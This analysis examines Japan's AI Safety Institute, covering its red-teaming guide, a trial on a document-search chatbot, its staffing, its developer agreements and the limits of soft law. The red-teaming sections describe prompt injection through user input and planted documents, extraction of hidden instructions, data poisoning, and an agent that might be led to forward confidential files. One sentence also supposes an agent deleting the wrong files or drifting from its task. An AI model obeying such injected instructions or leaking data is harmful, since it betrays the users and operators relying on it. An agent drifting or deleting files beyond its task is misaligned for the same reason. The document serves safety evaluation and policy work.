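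The guide works well as a general introduction for many kinds of company, and a public document is the wrong place for detailed questions about weapons. But Japan AISI could, without helping attackers, recommend that developers test a model with its safeguards removed, involve specialists and set a threshold in advance.

The Hiroshima code doesn't fill this gap, since it lists dangerous capabilities but gives no methods for measuring them. The largest foreign developers already have their own tests for biological and cyber capabilities, so they can manage without more detailed advice. A smaller company building its first highly capable model would need that advice most. It could follow both documents in good faith and still not know how much its model would help someone trying to make a weapon.

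## How does the institute's red-teaming method work?

In Japan AISI's fifteen-step method, a team attacks an AI system, records which attacks work, and reports to the people who have to fix the system. The exercise tests whether the system's safeguards hold against the attacks the team tries, but doesn't measure what the underlying model could do without those safeguards. It only partly covers AI agents.

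The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) is for companies that develop or provide systems built on LLMs. Japan AISI published the first edition in September 2024 and version 1.10 in March 2025, after trying the method on a working chatbot. Version 1.10 was still the newest edition listed on the guide's web page in August 2026. The guide comes with sample documents from the trial and an annex that explains each step in more detail. As with the evaluation guide, companies can adapt or ignore any of this material.

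### Who is on the team

The people who plan and carry out the attacks form the core of a red team. They need to know how attackers work and how systems are defended. Japan AISI also wants them to be independent of the system manager, who is in charge of developing or providing the system and usually has a release date to meet.

Experts on the system and its field join the attackers. For a medical chatbot, these might be data scientists, doctors, pharmacists and lawyers who know health law. A company without its own attackers can hire an outside firm, preferably under a contract that covers confidentiality, subcontracting and audits.

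The system manager, the security and IT departments, the risk managers and the executives are not on the red team but take part in some of the steps.

### Process 1: planning and preparation

1. **Decide to start.** The system manager, or the security or IT department, writes a proposal with the purpose, schedule and estimated cost. Executives approve it, and the company forms the team.
2. **Find the resources.** The system manager secures the budget, staff and tools, and hires outsiders if necessary.
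3. **Plan.** The red team studies the system and writes a red-teaming plan.
4. **Prepare the environment.** The red team and the system manager arrange accounts, access rights and logs. They also warn other departments, because the attacks may set off a lot of alarms.
5. **Prepare for trouble.** The team confirms whom to contact if something breaks, and agrees when to stop. If it finds a critical weakness, it should tell the people responsible at once and not wait for the report.

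In step 3, the team decides how much the testers should know about the system. In a black-box test, they know nothing about its internals, like most outside attackers. In a white-box test, they know its design and can tailor their attacks to it. In a gray-box test, they have part of this information.

How deeply a company can test each component depends on who made it. A company that rents a commercial model can usually test the model only as a black box, by entering prompts and reading the outputs, because only the developer can examine it more deeply. The company can still inspect its own filters and databases. Many companies in Japan are in this position because they use foreign models.

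The team also chooses whether to attack the live system or a test copy. Attacking the live system gives the most realistic results, but it may slow the service down, and if the system learns from its users' input, the attacks could damage it. A copy is safer but may behave differently.

### Process 2: planning and conducting attacks

6. **Write risk scenarios.** The attack planners lead, and the experts, the system manager and other departments contribute. The result is a list of things that could go wrong.
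7. **Write attack scenarios.** The attack planners work out how someone could cause each of these problems. They drop attacks that raise ethical, legal or social problems, but the report should still mention any serious risk they left untested.
8. **Attack.** The attack planners write step-by-step procedures, carry them out and note the results.
9. **Keep records.** The team saves logs of the attacks and screenshots of the ones that worked.
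10. **Clean up.** The attack planners announce that the attacks are over and ask for the temporary accounts to be closed and any relaxed defences to be restored.

Step 6 determines what the whole exercise will look for. The team starts with a diagram of how information moves between the model and the other components, and marks what needs protecting, such as personal data. It then considers how the company uses the model:

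- **What happens to the output?** A wrong answer that an employee reads may do little harm. If another computer automatically runs commands that the model writes, an attacker who controls the output might be able to shut down the whole system.
- **What does the model read?** An attacker could plant instructions in a web page or a company document that the model consults.
- **What does the model learn from?** If it trains on open datasets or on conversations with users, an attacker could tamper with that material.

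The attack planners then explain the attack in each candidate, and the data scientists and the IT or security staff estimate how feasible it is and what it would do to the system. The system manager, the field experts and the risk managers consider the damage to the business. The scenarios have to cover seven of the ten perspectives in the evaluation guide. The exercise doesn't cover the other three, which are explainability, data quality and verifiability.

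The annex includes a sample scoring system for choosing among the scenarios. The team gives feasibility and impact one to three points each and adds them up. A total of five or six is high, and the company should fix the problem in the current system. Three or four is medium, and the fix can wait until the company next replaces the system. A total of two requires no action.

This scale is workable for an office chatbot but would be a poor guide to dangerous capabilities. An attack that takes advanced expertise scores one for feasibility, so its total can never exceed four, however severe the result. The top score for impact goes to events such as a complete shutdown, a leak of confidential information or a severe disruption to business. If a frontier developer used the scale unchanged, it would give a rating of medium at most to an attack that let a trained biologist get help with a weapon,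 and it could put off the fix. Japan AISI presents the scale only as an example, so the developer could write a better one.

In step 7, the team plans an attack in three stages: getting past the checks on the model's input, making the model produce something harmful, and getting that output past the final checks. Japan AISI emphasises prompt injections, which either come directly from the user or are hidden in material the model reads. Other attacks try to reveal the operator's hidden instructions. The guide also describes older attacks on AI systems in general, such as corrupting the training data, copying a model by studying its answers, or working out whose data it learned from. Japan AISI acknowledges that red teaming is not a good way to discover corrupted training data.

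Step 8 begins with standard attacks on the model, which automated tools can run in large numbers. These tools often report successes that aren't real, so experts have to check the results. The attack planners then adapt the promising attacks to the system being tested, working backwards from the harmful result they want to produce. They try these attacks on the whole system and change their approach based on how it responds.

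An LLM may refuse a request once and comply the next time, so Japan AISI tells teams to repeat attacks and to define success in advance. It doesn't suggest a number of repetitions, though the number matters. If attempts are independent, a team that tries an attack with a 10% success rate ten times has about a 35% chance of never seeing it work. With thirty attempts, that chance falls to about 4%.

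### Process 3: reporting and developing improvement plans

11. **Analyse the results.** The attack planners discuss the weaknesses and the possible damage with the departments concerned.
12. **Report the results.** The attack planners write a report on what they tried, what worked and why they counted it as a success. The system manager and others check it for factual errors.
13. **Write the final report.** The system manager adds the likely effect on the business, rates the risks and suggests remedies. Executives see this report "if necessary".
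14. **Plan improvements.** The system manager writes an improvement plan with the security, IT and risk departments. Once executives approve it, the red team disbands.
15. **Follow up.** Executives review progress, and the company checks that the fixes work, if necessary by attacking the system again.

Step 13 weakens the independence that Japan AISI wants for the attackers. It makes sense for the system manager to assess the damage, because the manager knows the business better than the attackers do. But the manager has an interest in a mild rating, and executives may see only the manager's version, or nothing. The red team has also disbanded by the time the company makes most of the repairs. A company could solve both problems cheaply by sending the attackers' own report to the executives and keeping one attacker on until the fixes pass a second test.

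No step in the process involves sending the results to the government or to Japan AISI, and companies are supposed to guard the report closely because it could help an attacker. But a company that followed the guide would have a written record to draw on if officials asked about its testing under Article 16.

### When to repeat the exercise

The first exercise should "in principle" take place before release, and Japan AISI recommends thinking about attacks as early as the planning stage, when changes are cheaper. Companies should then repeat the exercise periodically or as needed, for example when a new kind of attack appears, or after further training of the model or changes to its hidden instructions, safeguards or input data. Later exercises can be smaller, covering a single component or threat.

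These triggers are sensible, but there is no fixed interval and no rule that a failed test should delay the release.

### The trial on a document-search chatbot

Japan AISI tried the method on a chatbot that an unnamed company's employees use for security work. The chatbot was a RAG system that answered from the company's documents. According to Japan AISI's final report on the trial, the information to protect was the company's know-how and personal data.

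The schedule covered four months. The report lists seventeen people, identified only by letters. Eight were on the red team, and five of those carried out the attacks. To give the attacks a chance of succeeding, the team assumed that somebody had uploaded a confidential document by mistake and that an attacker had planted a corrupted one.

The team wrote seven risk scenarios:

1. A malicious prompt makes the chatbot ignore its rules.
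2. Someone adds false material to the documents.
3. An attacker overloads the system until it stops.
4. The chatbot produces harmful answers.
5. Employees reach documents they have no right to see, because the chatbot's access rights don't match their own.
6. An administrator uploads a restricted document by mistake, and employees read it.
7. Garbled or mistaken input makes the answers unstable.

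Each of these led to three attack scenarios, for a total of 21. The team dropped the three about mismatched access rights. According to the annex, the team rated their feasibility as low because the environment did not manage access rights at all, so there were presumably no restrictions to get around.

The attackers first ran about 10,000 ready-made prompts against the model. They then tried 100 procedures on the whole system: 61 that they had prepared, 12 that they modified during the exercise and 27 new ones. Six worked and a seventh may have worked. The report groups these into three weaknesses:

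| Weakness | Impact | Feasibility | Overall | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users could override the chatbot's instructions | Mostly high | Low | Medium | Separate instructions from user input; filter suspicious text |
| The system did not filter out confidential documents | Medium | Medium | Medium | Scan documents before adding them; control access |
| Users might be able to see the hidden instructions | Low | Low | Low | Detect and block such requests |

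The team modified or invented three of the seven attacks during the exercise, and only a new attack exposed the third weakness. This supports Japan AISI's advice to treat prepared attacks as a starting point. A company that ran only an automated tool, or only its original list of attacks, would have missed part of what this team found.

The low feasibility score in the first row is hard to justify. On the sample scale, "low" means that an attack needs, for example, advanced expertise, new methods or special privileges. Yet the attackers had overridden the chatbot's instructions with ordinary typed text, and at the planning stage the team had rated the feasibility of such basic attacks as medium to high. The report notes that only employees used the chatbot, that staff reviewed its answers before customers saw them, and that no other system acted on its output. These are good reasons to expect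 limited damage, but they mostly concern impact, which the team rated as high. A medium feasibility score would have brought the high-impact risks to a total of five, and the company would have had to fix them in the current system. The report instead concludes that no urgent action is needed.

The trial also had gaps. The team set a high standard for controlling harmful output. Employees might need information about hacking for their work, but the chatbot was not to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of the 21 attack scenarios mentions those weapons, though they do mention hate speech and violent content. The team also set a high standard for preventing false information but did not check whether the chatbot's answers were true.

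Japan AISI published three sample documents from the trial, all in Japanese: a spreadsheet with the scenarios and results, the attackers' report and the final report. They are probably the most useful part of the package for a company new to red-teaming, because they show how much detail to include and who should write what. According to the final report, the team did not always prove that an attack had fully succeeded, and other weaknesses may exist.

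### Testing safeguards and measuring capability

A red team has found a real weakness if it can show that its attack worked. Failed attacks are much weaker evidence that a system is secure. Japan AISI warns that real attackers may succeed where testers failed, because testers have limited time and resources.

Even a perfect red-teaming exercise would answer only one of two questions about a dangerous model. Consider a developer whose model is good at finding flaws in software:

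| | Testing safeguards | Measuring capability |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can an attacker get forbidden help from this system? | How much could the model do if nothing held it back? |
| What the tester uses | The product, with its filters and refusals | A version with as few restrictions as possible |
| Example of a test | Try to trick it into writing an attack program | Let it attack a practice network and see how far it gets |
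| Main way to go wrong | Testers try too few attacks | Testers don't bring out the model's full ability |
| When to repeat it | The safeguards or the known attacks change | The model or its tools improve |

The developer needs both answers because a weakness in the safeguards matters far more if the model is very good at hacking.

A capability test would also improve the red teaming. Step 6 requires the team to estimate the damage a successful attack would do. For a leaked salary file, the company can work this out from the file. For help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, the damage depends on how good the help is, which the team can only guess without a capability test.

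None of the fifteen steps includes such a measurement. The start of step 8 comes closest, when the team sends thousands of prompts to the model itself, but it does this to see which tricks get past the model's defences. White-box testing doesn't include one either, because the testers use their knowledge of the system to break its safeguards. The team may relax some defences during the exercise, mainly to avoid flooding the company with alerts.

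Japan AISI's red-teaming guide has no capability test. That alone isn't a mistake, since Japan AISI describes red teaming as one evaluation method among several, but its evaluation guide has no capability test either. A frontier developer could adapt the red-teaming method fairly easily. It could keep the independent team, emergency plan, record-keeping and reports, and replace the attacks in steps 6 to 8 with difficult tasks for a model without safeguards. It would also have to decide beforehand what result would be too dangerous. A company that rents its model can't run this test because it can't remove the developer's safeguards.

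### Does the method cover agents?

AI agents appear in the guide mainly as tools for the red team. An agent given a goal and a strategy can write its own attacks and sometimes find one that experts had not considered. The guide has no separate procedure for testing agents.

Parts of the method would still work for an agent that reads email and manages files. The team checks whether other software acts on the model's output, whether plug-ins have more permissions than they need, and whether hidden instructions can reach the model through documents. For example, a team could send the agent a message with a hidden instruction and see whether it forwards a confidential document.

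More seriously, the method assumes an attacker. An agent may delete the wrong files because it misunderstood its task, or drift from its goal over a long job, without being attacked. The evaluation guide covers these problems under observation and control, a perspective that is not among the seven that red teams have to cover. A company can therefore learn from the evaluation guide that it should be able to stop a runaway agent, but the red-teaming guide has no procedure for testing whether the company can do so.

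## What can the Japan AI Safety Institute test itself?

In spring 2026, Japan AISI could test very little on its own. It had about 30 staff, and the Cabinet Office concluded in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026) that the institute lacked the people and money to build evaluation tools or evaluate models itself. The government had just increased its funding sharply and wants it to grow to about 200 people. Japan AISI has signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but the published summaries describe exchanges of knowledge and don't mention access to models.

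### A unit without powers

Japan AISI is a unit of the IPA, which the economy ministry and the Digital Agency oversee. According to Japan AISI's official overview (2026), twelve ministries and agencies take part in its work, along with the IPA and four national research bodies, including RIKEN. The Cabinet Office leads the council that reviews government policy for the institute.

The Act gives Japan AISI no powers. The institute can't demand a model or test results, inspect a company or delay a release. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*, a legal briefing, describes it as an expert body that doesn't issue fines or approvals.

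This structure causes practical problems. Japan AISI calls itself a "virtual organization" in its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the English edition of its annual report. The bodies involved have different rules for managing information, and the layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. A developer considering sharing an unreleased model would have reason to worry about both.

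Akiko Murakami, a former IBM researcher, has led the institute since February 2024 while also holding a senior data post at the insurance group Sompo. Nimura (2025) explained in a talk for the institute, *Trends and risk of AI and how to mitigate them*, that many of the staff are on loan from ministries and companies. These staff know how businesses use AI, but they may take what they learn about testing with them when they leave.

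### Staff and budget

The figures below come from the Cabinet Office's April 2026 paper. They cover only supplementary budgets, which the government adds to the annual budget, so they do not include everything Japan AISI had to spend. Japan's fiscal year starts in April.

| Date | Staff | Supplementary budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | — | 380 million yen |
| Fiscal 2025 | 31 at the time of the paper, including people with other posts at the IPA or RIKEN | 8.8 billion yen |
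| Fiscal 2026 | 60 (target) | — |
| Fiscal 2028 | 100 (target) | — |
| No date | About 200 (target) | — |

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi set the largest staffing target, 200 people, on 19 December 2025, when she told ministers to aim for an institute the size of Britain's. A Liberal Democratic Party subcommittee had proposed 60 people as a first step. The Cabinet Office's roadmap goes only as far as 100, so there was no schedule for reaching 200.

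The British institute had more than 200 staff, about 90 of them specialists, and an initial budget of £100 million (about 20 billion yen). Japan's 8.8 billion yen is less than half that, but about 23 times the amount in the previous supplementary budget. It also has to pay for a lot besides testing frontier models, including research on the safety of robots that work alongside people.

Hiring may now be the harder problem. Japan AISI attributes this to a shortage of AI specialists and limits on civil servants' pay. The party subcommittee wanted the institute to be free to offer higher salaries and also asked for stable annual grants. One-off funding can buy computers but is a poor basis for permanent research jobs.

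To fill some of the gap, the Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend 13 officials for one or two years, starting between April and July 2026. Five would work on guidelines, data quality and certification for fields such as healthcare and finance, and three on AI security and national security. The others would handle administration, foreign relations and a survey of how people use AI. The institute was recruiting researchers separately.

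By July 2026 Japan AISI had merged its six teams into three, one of them for evaluation and research. That suggests evaluation had become a higher priority, though the overview gives no staff numbers.

### What it has built so far

In September 2025, Japan AISI released a free evaluation tool based on its two guides. The tool comes with its source code and test data, which a company can adapt to its own AI system. Japan AISI also wanted the tool as a concrete example to show its counterparts abroad when explaining the Japanese approach.

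Outsiders seem to have done much of the technical work. According to the Cabinet Office, Japan AISI paid NEC and others to develop a tool that automatically checks AI output for harmful information, then published it under its own name. Its partner, the National Institute of Informatics, produced data for making the output of Japanese language models safer, which Japan AISI passed on to other countries. Using contractors and partners was reasonable for a team of 30 with little choice, but it meant that Japan AISI missed some of the experience of writing tests itself, which is one of the best ways to learn why they fail.

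About ten companies then joined a task force to give feedback on the tool. They first discussed how to balance safety with business growth, and who the tool was for. Japan AISI's summary of the task force's work (2026) leaves the detailed technical requirements to fiscal 2026. That order is sensible because using the tool is voluntary, and companies won't use it if it doesn't fit their work. It also means the tool was still at an early stage.

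Automated red teaming would let a small team try far more attacks than it could by hand, but progress on it has also been slow. Japan AISI ran a preliminary study between January and April 2025. Economy ministry slides from October 2025 still listed an automated red-teaming tool among the things it aimed to build, with technical support from national research institutes.

The institute has made more progress in bringing companies together. In March 2025 it set up a working group with four subgroups, on robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment (checking a product against a standard). More than 30 organisations take part, choosing practical uses of AI and trying out evaluations on them. A separate project to create shared Japanese safety benchmarks began in October 2025, and its subcommittees spent the rest of the fiscal year on design and sample data.

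This work could be very useful to a hospital choosing an AI system, but it gives the government almost no information about the dangerous capabilities of the system's underlying model, which a foreign developer probably trained.

### Joint tests with other countries

Japan AISI belongs to a ten-member network of public bodies from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network first met in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Cabinet Office considers Japan AISI's leadership of the network's joint testing work one of the institute's main achievements.

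The network published reports on its second and third joint exercises in June and July 2025. The second exercise was about how to evaluate models in different languages. This subject suits Japan because a safeguard that works in English may fail when someone makes the same request in Japanese, and an evaluator who reads only English could miss the failure. Japan AISI can also offer foreign developers its expertise in Japanese in return for access.

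Japan AISI presents these exercises as a way to share evaluation methods, and its annual report gives no scores for individual models. The exercises are good evidence that Japan AISI's staff can run tests alongside more experienced institutes. To judge a new frontier model by itself, the institute would also have to choose the tests, get the model to perform at its full ability and defend its conclusion against the developer's objections, and the exercises are only weak evidence that it could do this.

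Staff have also taken part in a red-teaming challenge in Singapore, and in January 2026 Japan AISI brought private Japanese security companies along. That could help build a pool of testers for later work, since the institute is unlikely to employ enough red-teamers itself.

### Has it evaluated a frontier model?

There is no public evidence that Japan AISI has evaluated a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, before or after release. The Cabinet Office listed such evaluations as future work in April 2026. It also noted that the institute did not check models for hidden backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer users' beliefs, all of which matter for national security. The institute had produced only guides for companies because its staff and budget were limited. The economy ministry's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a spending plan from January, cites the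 same shortages as the cause.

That verdict is a little harsh, given the evaluation tool and the joint exercises. Both ministries also had a reason to stress the institute's weaknesses, because they were arguing for a larger one. But they help to run the institute, and nothing in Japan AISI's own annual report contradicts them on frontier models. The report lists an environment for independent evaluation, and tests of how people could misuse frontier AI, as future plans.

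Under the roadmap, Japan AISI would build its test environment before it starts evaluating models. The tests planned up to fiscal 2028 cover help with making chemical and biological weapons, as well as deepfakes and copyright infringement. Officials also want to test new products from companies that have signed a memorandum with the institute. The revised AI Basic Plan of July 2026 kept this direction, and the November outline would give the institute a larger role.

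### The agreements with developers

Japan AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. According to its announcement, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), the two will exchange information and best practice on how companies can evaluate the capabilities, limitations and risks of their models. The Cabinet Office adds that they will cooperate on developing tools and benchmarks.

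A memorandum with OpenAI followed on 29 May 2026. According to Japan AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026), its aim is to "explore opportunities for cooperation" on safety evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity. The two organisations will also exchange views on safety in particular industries and maintain a dialogue.

Neither summary mentions testing models before release, testing versions without safeguards, or a right to publish results. The full texts might go further, or the parties might have confidential arrangements. In April 2026, the Cabinet Office described the Anthropic memorandum in a paper that also criticised the institute for not evaluating models. If broader terms of either kind existed, the office either did not know about them or chose to leave them out. Google has no publicly known agreement with Japan AISI.

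The same companies have gone further with the American and British institutes. When Anthropic opened its Tokyo office, it presented the Japanese memorandum as building on its formal agreements with the American institute and its ongoing work with the British one. The two institutes jointly evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024. The British institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* refers to existing joint work on testing frontier models. The Cabinet Office also says that the British institute has privileged access to leading models and that the American institute has agreements to test models before release.

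### Access to Claude Mythos

Japan did get access to one of the most capable models of 2026, but for a different purpose. Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos in April and at first limited it mainly to American companies, because its skill at finding software flaws could also help attackers. Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Japan's finance minister on 12 May of plans to give Japan access. On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including the Japanese government and several Japanese banks.

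The government wanted Mythos for cyber defence. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) names the National Cybersecurity Office as the body working with companies to repair their software, and does not mention a role for Japan AISI. Officials who use Mythos to search for flaws in a bank's systems will learn something about the model's abilities, but not necessarily how easily a criminal could get past its safeguards or what it can do in other fields, such as biology. Those questions need a separate evaluation, and permission to use the model for defence may not cover attacking it to test its safeguards.

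Japan received access almost two months after the launch, when the developer had already decided who could use the model and on what terms. Testing at that point can help with defence, but it is too late to influence the first release.

A Japanese evaluator could also lose access to a model quickly, even if the developer wanted to cooperate. On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had announced three days earlier. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone. Access had not resumed by 17 June, according to the Daiwa Institute of Research, a Japanese think tank. The order concerned newer models than the one Japan had obtained that month, so it did not necessarily affect the cyber defence work.

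### When must the government take a developer's word?

Officials can only ask for test results, so they need a way to judge what developers report. Suppose a developer reports that its model gave beginners no useful help with a biological weapon. The model may be weak in biology, or the developer may have tested it badly. Officials without specialists of their own would struggle to tell which.

How much Japan AISI could check depends on the kind of access it has:

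| Access | What Japan AISI could test | Does the developer have to agree? |
|---|---|---|
| A product on public sale | Whether the safeguards withstand its attacks | No, though the developer may forbid such tests in its terms or close the account |
| A model whose weights anyone can download | The safeguards, and what the model can do without them | No |
| A closed model without its safeguards | What the model can do at full strength | Yes |
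| A model before release | The risks, while the developer can still change its plans | Yes |

Japan AISI could do a good deal of testing without anyone's permission if it had the staff and computers. It could buy access to a commercial chatbot and check whether it gives forbidden help when asked in Japanese. It could also download an open-weight model, remove the safeguards and measure how well it hacks. A larger budget would directly help with both.

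Money alone won't get the institute the last two kinds of access, which matter most for testing closed models for dangerous capabilities. Even without that access, having its own specialists would help it judge the developer's claims. They could ask how many hours the testers spent, request the raw answers, or repeat a few of the tests on the public version. A developer that expects such questions also has a reason to test more carefully.

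### Trust and dependence

The argument for keeping Japan AISI out of enforcement is that companies will show their problems to people who can't punish them. An engineer may discuss a failed safeguard frankly with a technical institute, but would probably call a lawyer first if the institute could fine the company. Companies' willingness to join the task force and the working group fits this argument, though those groups mostly deal with ordinary business uses and ask for little sensitive information.

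Murakami proposed a role of this kind at an expert panel meeting in April 2026, whose minutes Japan's Cabinet Office published. Many companies divide control of risk into three lines: the staff who run the business, the risk managers who oversee them, and the auditors who check both. Murakami argued that fixed rules can't keep up with AI and placed the institute at line "1.5", between companies and the ministries that supervise them. Murakami also thought the state needed its own ability to measure AI.

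The Cabinet Office calls Japan AISI a neutral third party that verifies the safety of AI. The institute can also advise companies, but it will find it harder to judge the result impartially if it helped a company decide what is acceptable. It could reduce this problem by having different staff advise companies and test their models, which is more realistic with 200 people than with 30.

Britain's experience weakens the idea that staying out of enforcement is enough to gain access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary. All three institutes therefore depend on cooperation, yet Japan's has gained much less access. The likelier explanation is that the other two have more to offer developers. The British institute has recruited people from OpenAI and Google and can find weaknesses that a developer's own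 staff have missed, so the developer benefits from giving it access. If that is right, Japan AISI can best improve its access by becoming good at testing, perhaps starting with Japanese-language attacks and open-weight models.

Skill would not guarantee Japan AISI access to models, however. A developer that shares a model voluntarily can choose the version, allow only three days for the tests, or stop cooperating after a bad result. It is most likely to do so when the results would embarrass it, which is when the government most needs them. The party subcommittee wanted the world's developers to commission Japan AISI to evaluate their models before release. Such requests would show confidence in the institute, but relying on them would give it a reason to avoid upsetting those companies.

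The government also wants Japan AISI to give technical support to investigations under Article 16. Its help would let officials ask better questions. But a company that has confidentially disclosed a weakness to the institute may fear that the institute will tell the Cabinet Office, and disclose less next time. Japan AISI could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance with each developer what it may pass on, with an exception for serious and immediate dangers.

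## Can a regime without penalties lead developers to assess serious risks?

Soft law can push companies that depend on Japanese customers and officials to assess ordinary risks, such as leaks and false answers. It has much less influence on a foreign developer deciding whether to test a new model's ability to help with biological weapons. The largest foreign developers run such tests anyway, but there is little evidence that they do so because of Japan.

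The case for relying on soft law rests on four premises:

- Companies know what the government expects.
- They lose something if they ignore it.
- What they find out reaches the government.
- The government can tell a sound assessment from a poor one.

If one of these conditions isn't met, the others can't make up for it. A company may want to please the Cabinet Office and still run a useless test because nobody has described a useful one. A careless test may have no consequences for the company if no official sees the results.

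### Do companies know what the government expects?

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) cites a Japanese interviewee who said that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". This is one person's account, but it matches what the government's study group said about Japanese companies' attitude to compliance.

Even a company willing to comply needs instructions it can follow, and neither the ministries nor Japan AISI has explained how to measure a dangerous capability.

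Awareness of the Hiroshima code's reporting scheme is also shallow. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) presents a survey about the scheme with 110 responses from researchers, companies, policymakers and public-interest groups. About half of respondents had heard of the scheme but did not know it in detail. Researchers were the largest group, so the results give little information about Japanese companies. Even companies that took part in the scheme had told its organisers that they weren't sure whether to report on their whole organisation or on particular AI systems.

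The largest developers already know, without guidance from Japan, which capabilities are dangerous and what a serious assessment involves. Microsoft's safety framework, for example, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it 75% for disclosing which risks it tracks. But these companies set their own standards and can change them.

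### Reputation

Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo try to explain how guidelines can bind companies without penalties. KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* summarises their review, published in the journal *Risk Sciences*. They point to Japan's tradition of administrative guidance, companies' concern for compliance and reputation, and close coordination between ministries and organised business. In their surveys, Japanese respondents scored among the highest on tests of AI knowledge but were reluctant to use AI, mainly because they did not trust it. A company may therefore win customers by showing that its product is safe.

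This explanation is convincing for a Japanese telecommunications company, which will deal with the same ministry for decades, but less so for a foreign developer with a small office in Tokyo, whose managers probably worry more about lawmakers and journalists in other countries.

Foreign companies do sometimes respond. In February 2026, TikTok's head of public policy in Japan reported to ruling-party lawmakers on Seedance 2.0, a video generator made by TikTok's parent company. The Liberal Democratic Party's policy paper *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (May 2026) lists this meeting and credits requests from the government and the party with some improvements by foreign companies in copyright disputes. As with Sora 2 and Grok, though, the harm was visible, and harm damages a company's reputation only if people learn about it.

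Outsiders could learn more if somebody ranked developers' safety reports. The companies and other bodies that file reports under the Hiroshima scheme strongly oppose this, according to *G7 AI transparency reporting* by the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), the intergovernmental body that runs the scheme. They fear that rankings would penalise honesty and discourage others from joining. Their fear is reasonable, because a company that admitted a failed test could rank below one that had tested nothing. But if nobody compares the reports, a careful developer gains little advantage over a careless one. Bogen and colleagues add that companies may resist comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices.

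### Public contracts, customers and sector regulators

Public procurement comes closest to a penalty, because a supplier that ignores the buyer's conditions can lose the sale. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* classified every positive provision in Japan's 2026 guideline on government procurement as a requirement or an enforcement rule, although the guideline creates no legally enforceable duty. The interviewee also thought that compliance in Japan came through sourcing and bidding. However, the classification covers only the guideline's text and doesn't show how often ministries turn bidders away.

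Procurement can influence a foreign developer indirectly. If a Japanese software firm bids to supply a ministry with a system built on a foreign model, the ministry can ask for safety evidence that only the model's developer has. The developer may supply it to help its customer, or decide that one contract isn't worth the disclosure. The government's bargaining position is weakest with the most capable models, because it may need them more than the developer needs the business. In spring 2026, for example, Japan wanted access to Claude Mythos for cyber defence, and a buyer in that position can't easily set conditions.

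Private customers can make similar demands. The OECD found that companies selling AI to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts. But customers ask about risks to themselves, which differ from the risks to society. A hospital might refuse to buy a diagnostic tool without figures on how often it misses tumours. It has little reason to ask whether the underlying model could help someone make a nerve agent, because an attack would mostly harm people unconnected to the hospital.

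Sector regulators put added pressure on companies that need their permission to operate. In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank's 2026 guidance on AI is formally soft law, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. Japanese banks also depend on a regulator, and the Liberal Democratic Party wants the Financial Services Agency to organise joint exercises against AI-driven attacks and write guidance on using AI for defence. Japan AISI lists other ministries' guidance for healthcare, farming, local government and defence research.

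These ministries can press a bank or a hospital to check the AI it buys. A developer that only supplies a general-purpose model has no banking or medical licence to lose. Regulated customers may ask it questions, but these will mostly concern banking or medicine.

### Negligence claims

A person harmed by an AI system can sue under Article 709 of the Civil Code, regardless of what the AI Promotion Act omits. The claimant must prove negligence, the infringement of a protected interest, damage and a causal link. Negligence means failing to avoid harm that the defendant could have foreseen. The required level of care depends on the size of the risk, the gravity of the harm and what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would do.

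METI's *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026) explains how courts might apply these rules to AI. METI published it on 9 April after discussions with a group of experts. Courts are free to reject the ministry's reading of existing law.

Following the AI Guidelines for Business can help a company defend itself against a claim of negligence, although METI doesn't consider compliance proof of care or non-compliance proof of negligence. If a company analysed its risks along the lines of the guidelines and an unusual danger still emerged, it could cite the analysis as evidence that the danger was hard to foresee. Reasonable precautions against the risks it did expect would also count in its favour. This gives companies a practical reason to assess risks and keep records.

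A customer can protect itself similarly by obtaining the developer's evaluation of the product's performance, limitations and risks, and checking that the product suits its work. Customers are therefore more likely to ask developers for evaluations.

METI distinguishes AI that supports a person's decision from AI that replaces it, and considers most current systems to be the supporting kind. When a person makes the final decision, METI expects courts to hold the developer liable to third parties only in limited circumstances, such as when the developer failed to explain what the system can't do or left out safeguards against a risk that users couldn't easily control. METI cites a 2018 case in which a driver followed a navigation system down an overgrown road and scratched the car. The Fukushima District Court rejected the claim against the manufacturers because the driver should have judged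 the road.

In METI's example of deliberate misuse, an employee of a clothing company uses an image generator to exploit a celebrity's likeness. The employee is liable, but the developer is liable too only if it wrongly assisted. To decide this, METI considers how probable and serious the infringement was and how well the developer could have recognised it. The developer in the example is not liable because it trained the model on about a billion images, took steps to stop it from copying originals, and had seen no other close likeness of the celebrity.

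METI contrasts this with a 2001 Supreme Court judgment against a company that leased karaoke machines to bars. The court held that before delivering each machine, the company should have confirmed that the bar had a music licence or had applied for one. Without that check, copyright infringement was very likely.

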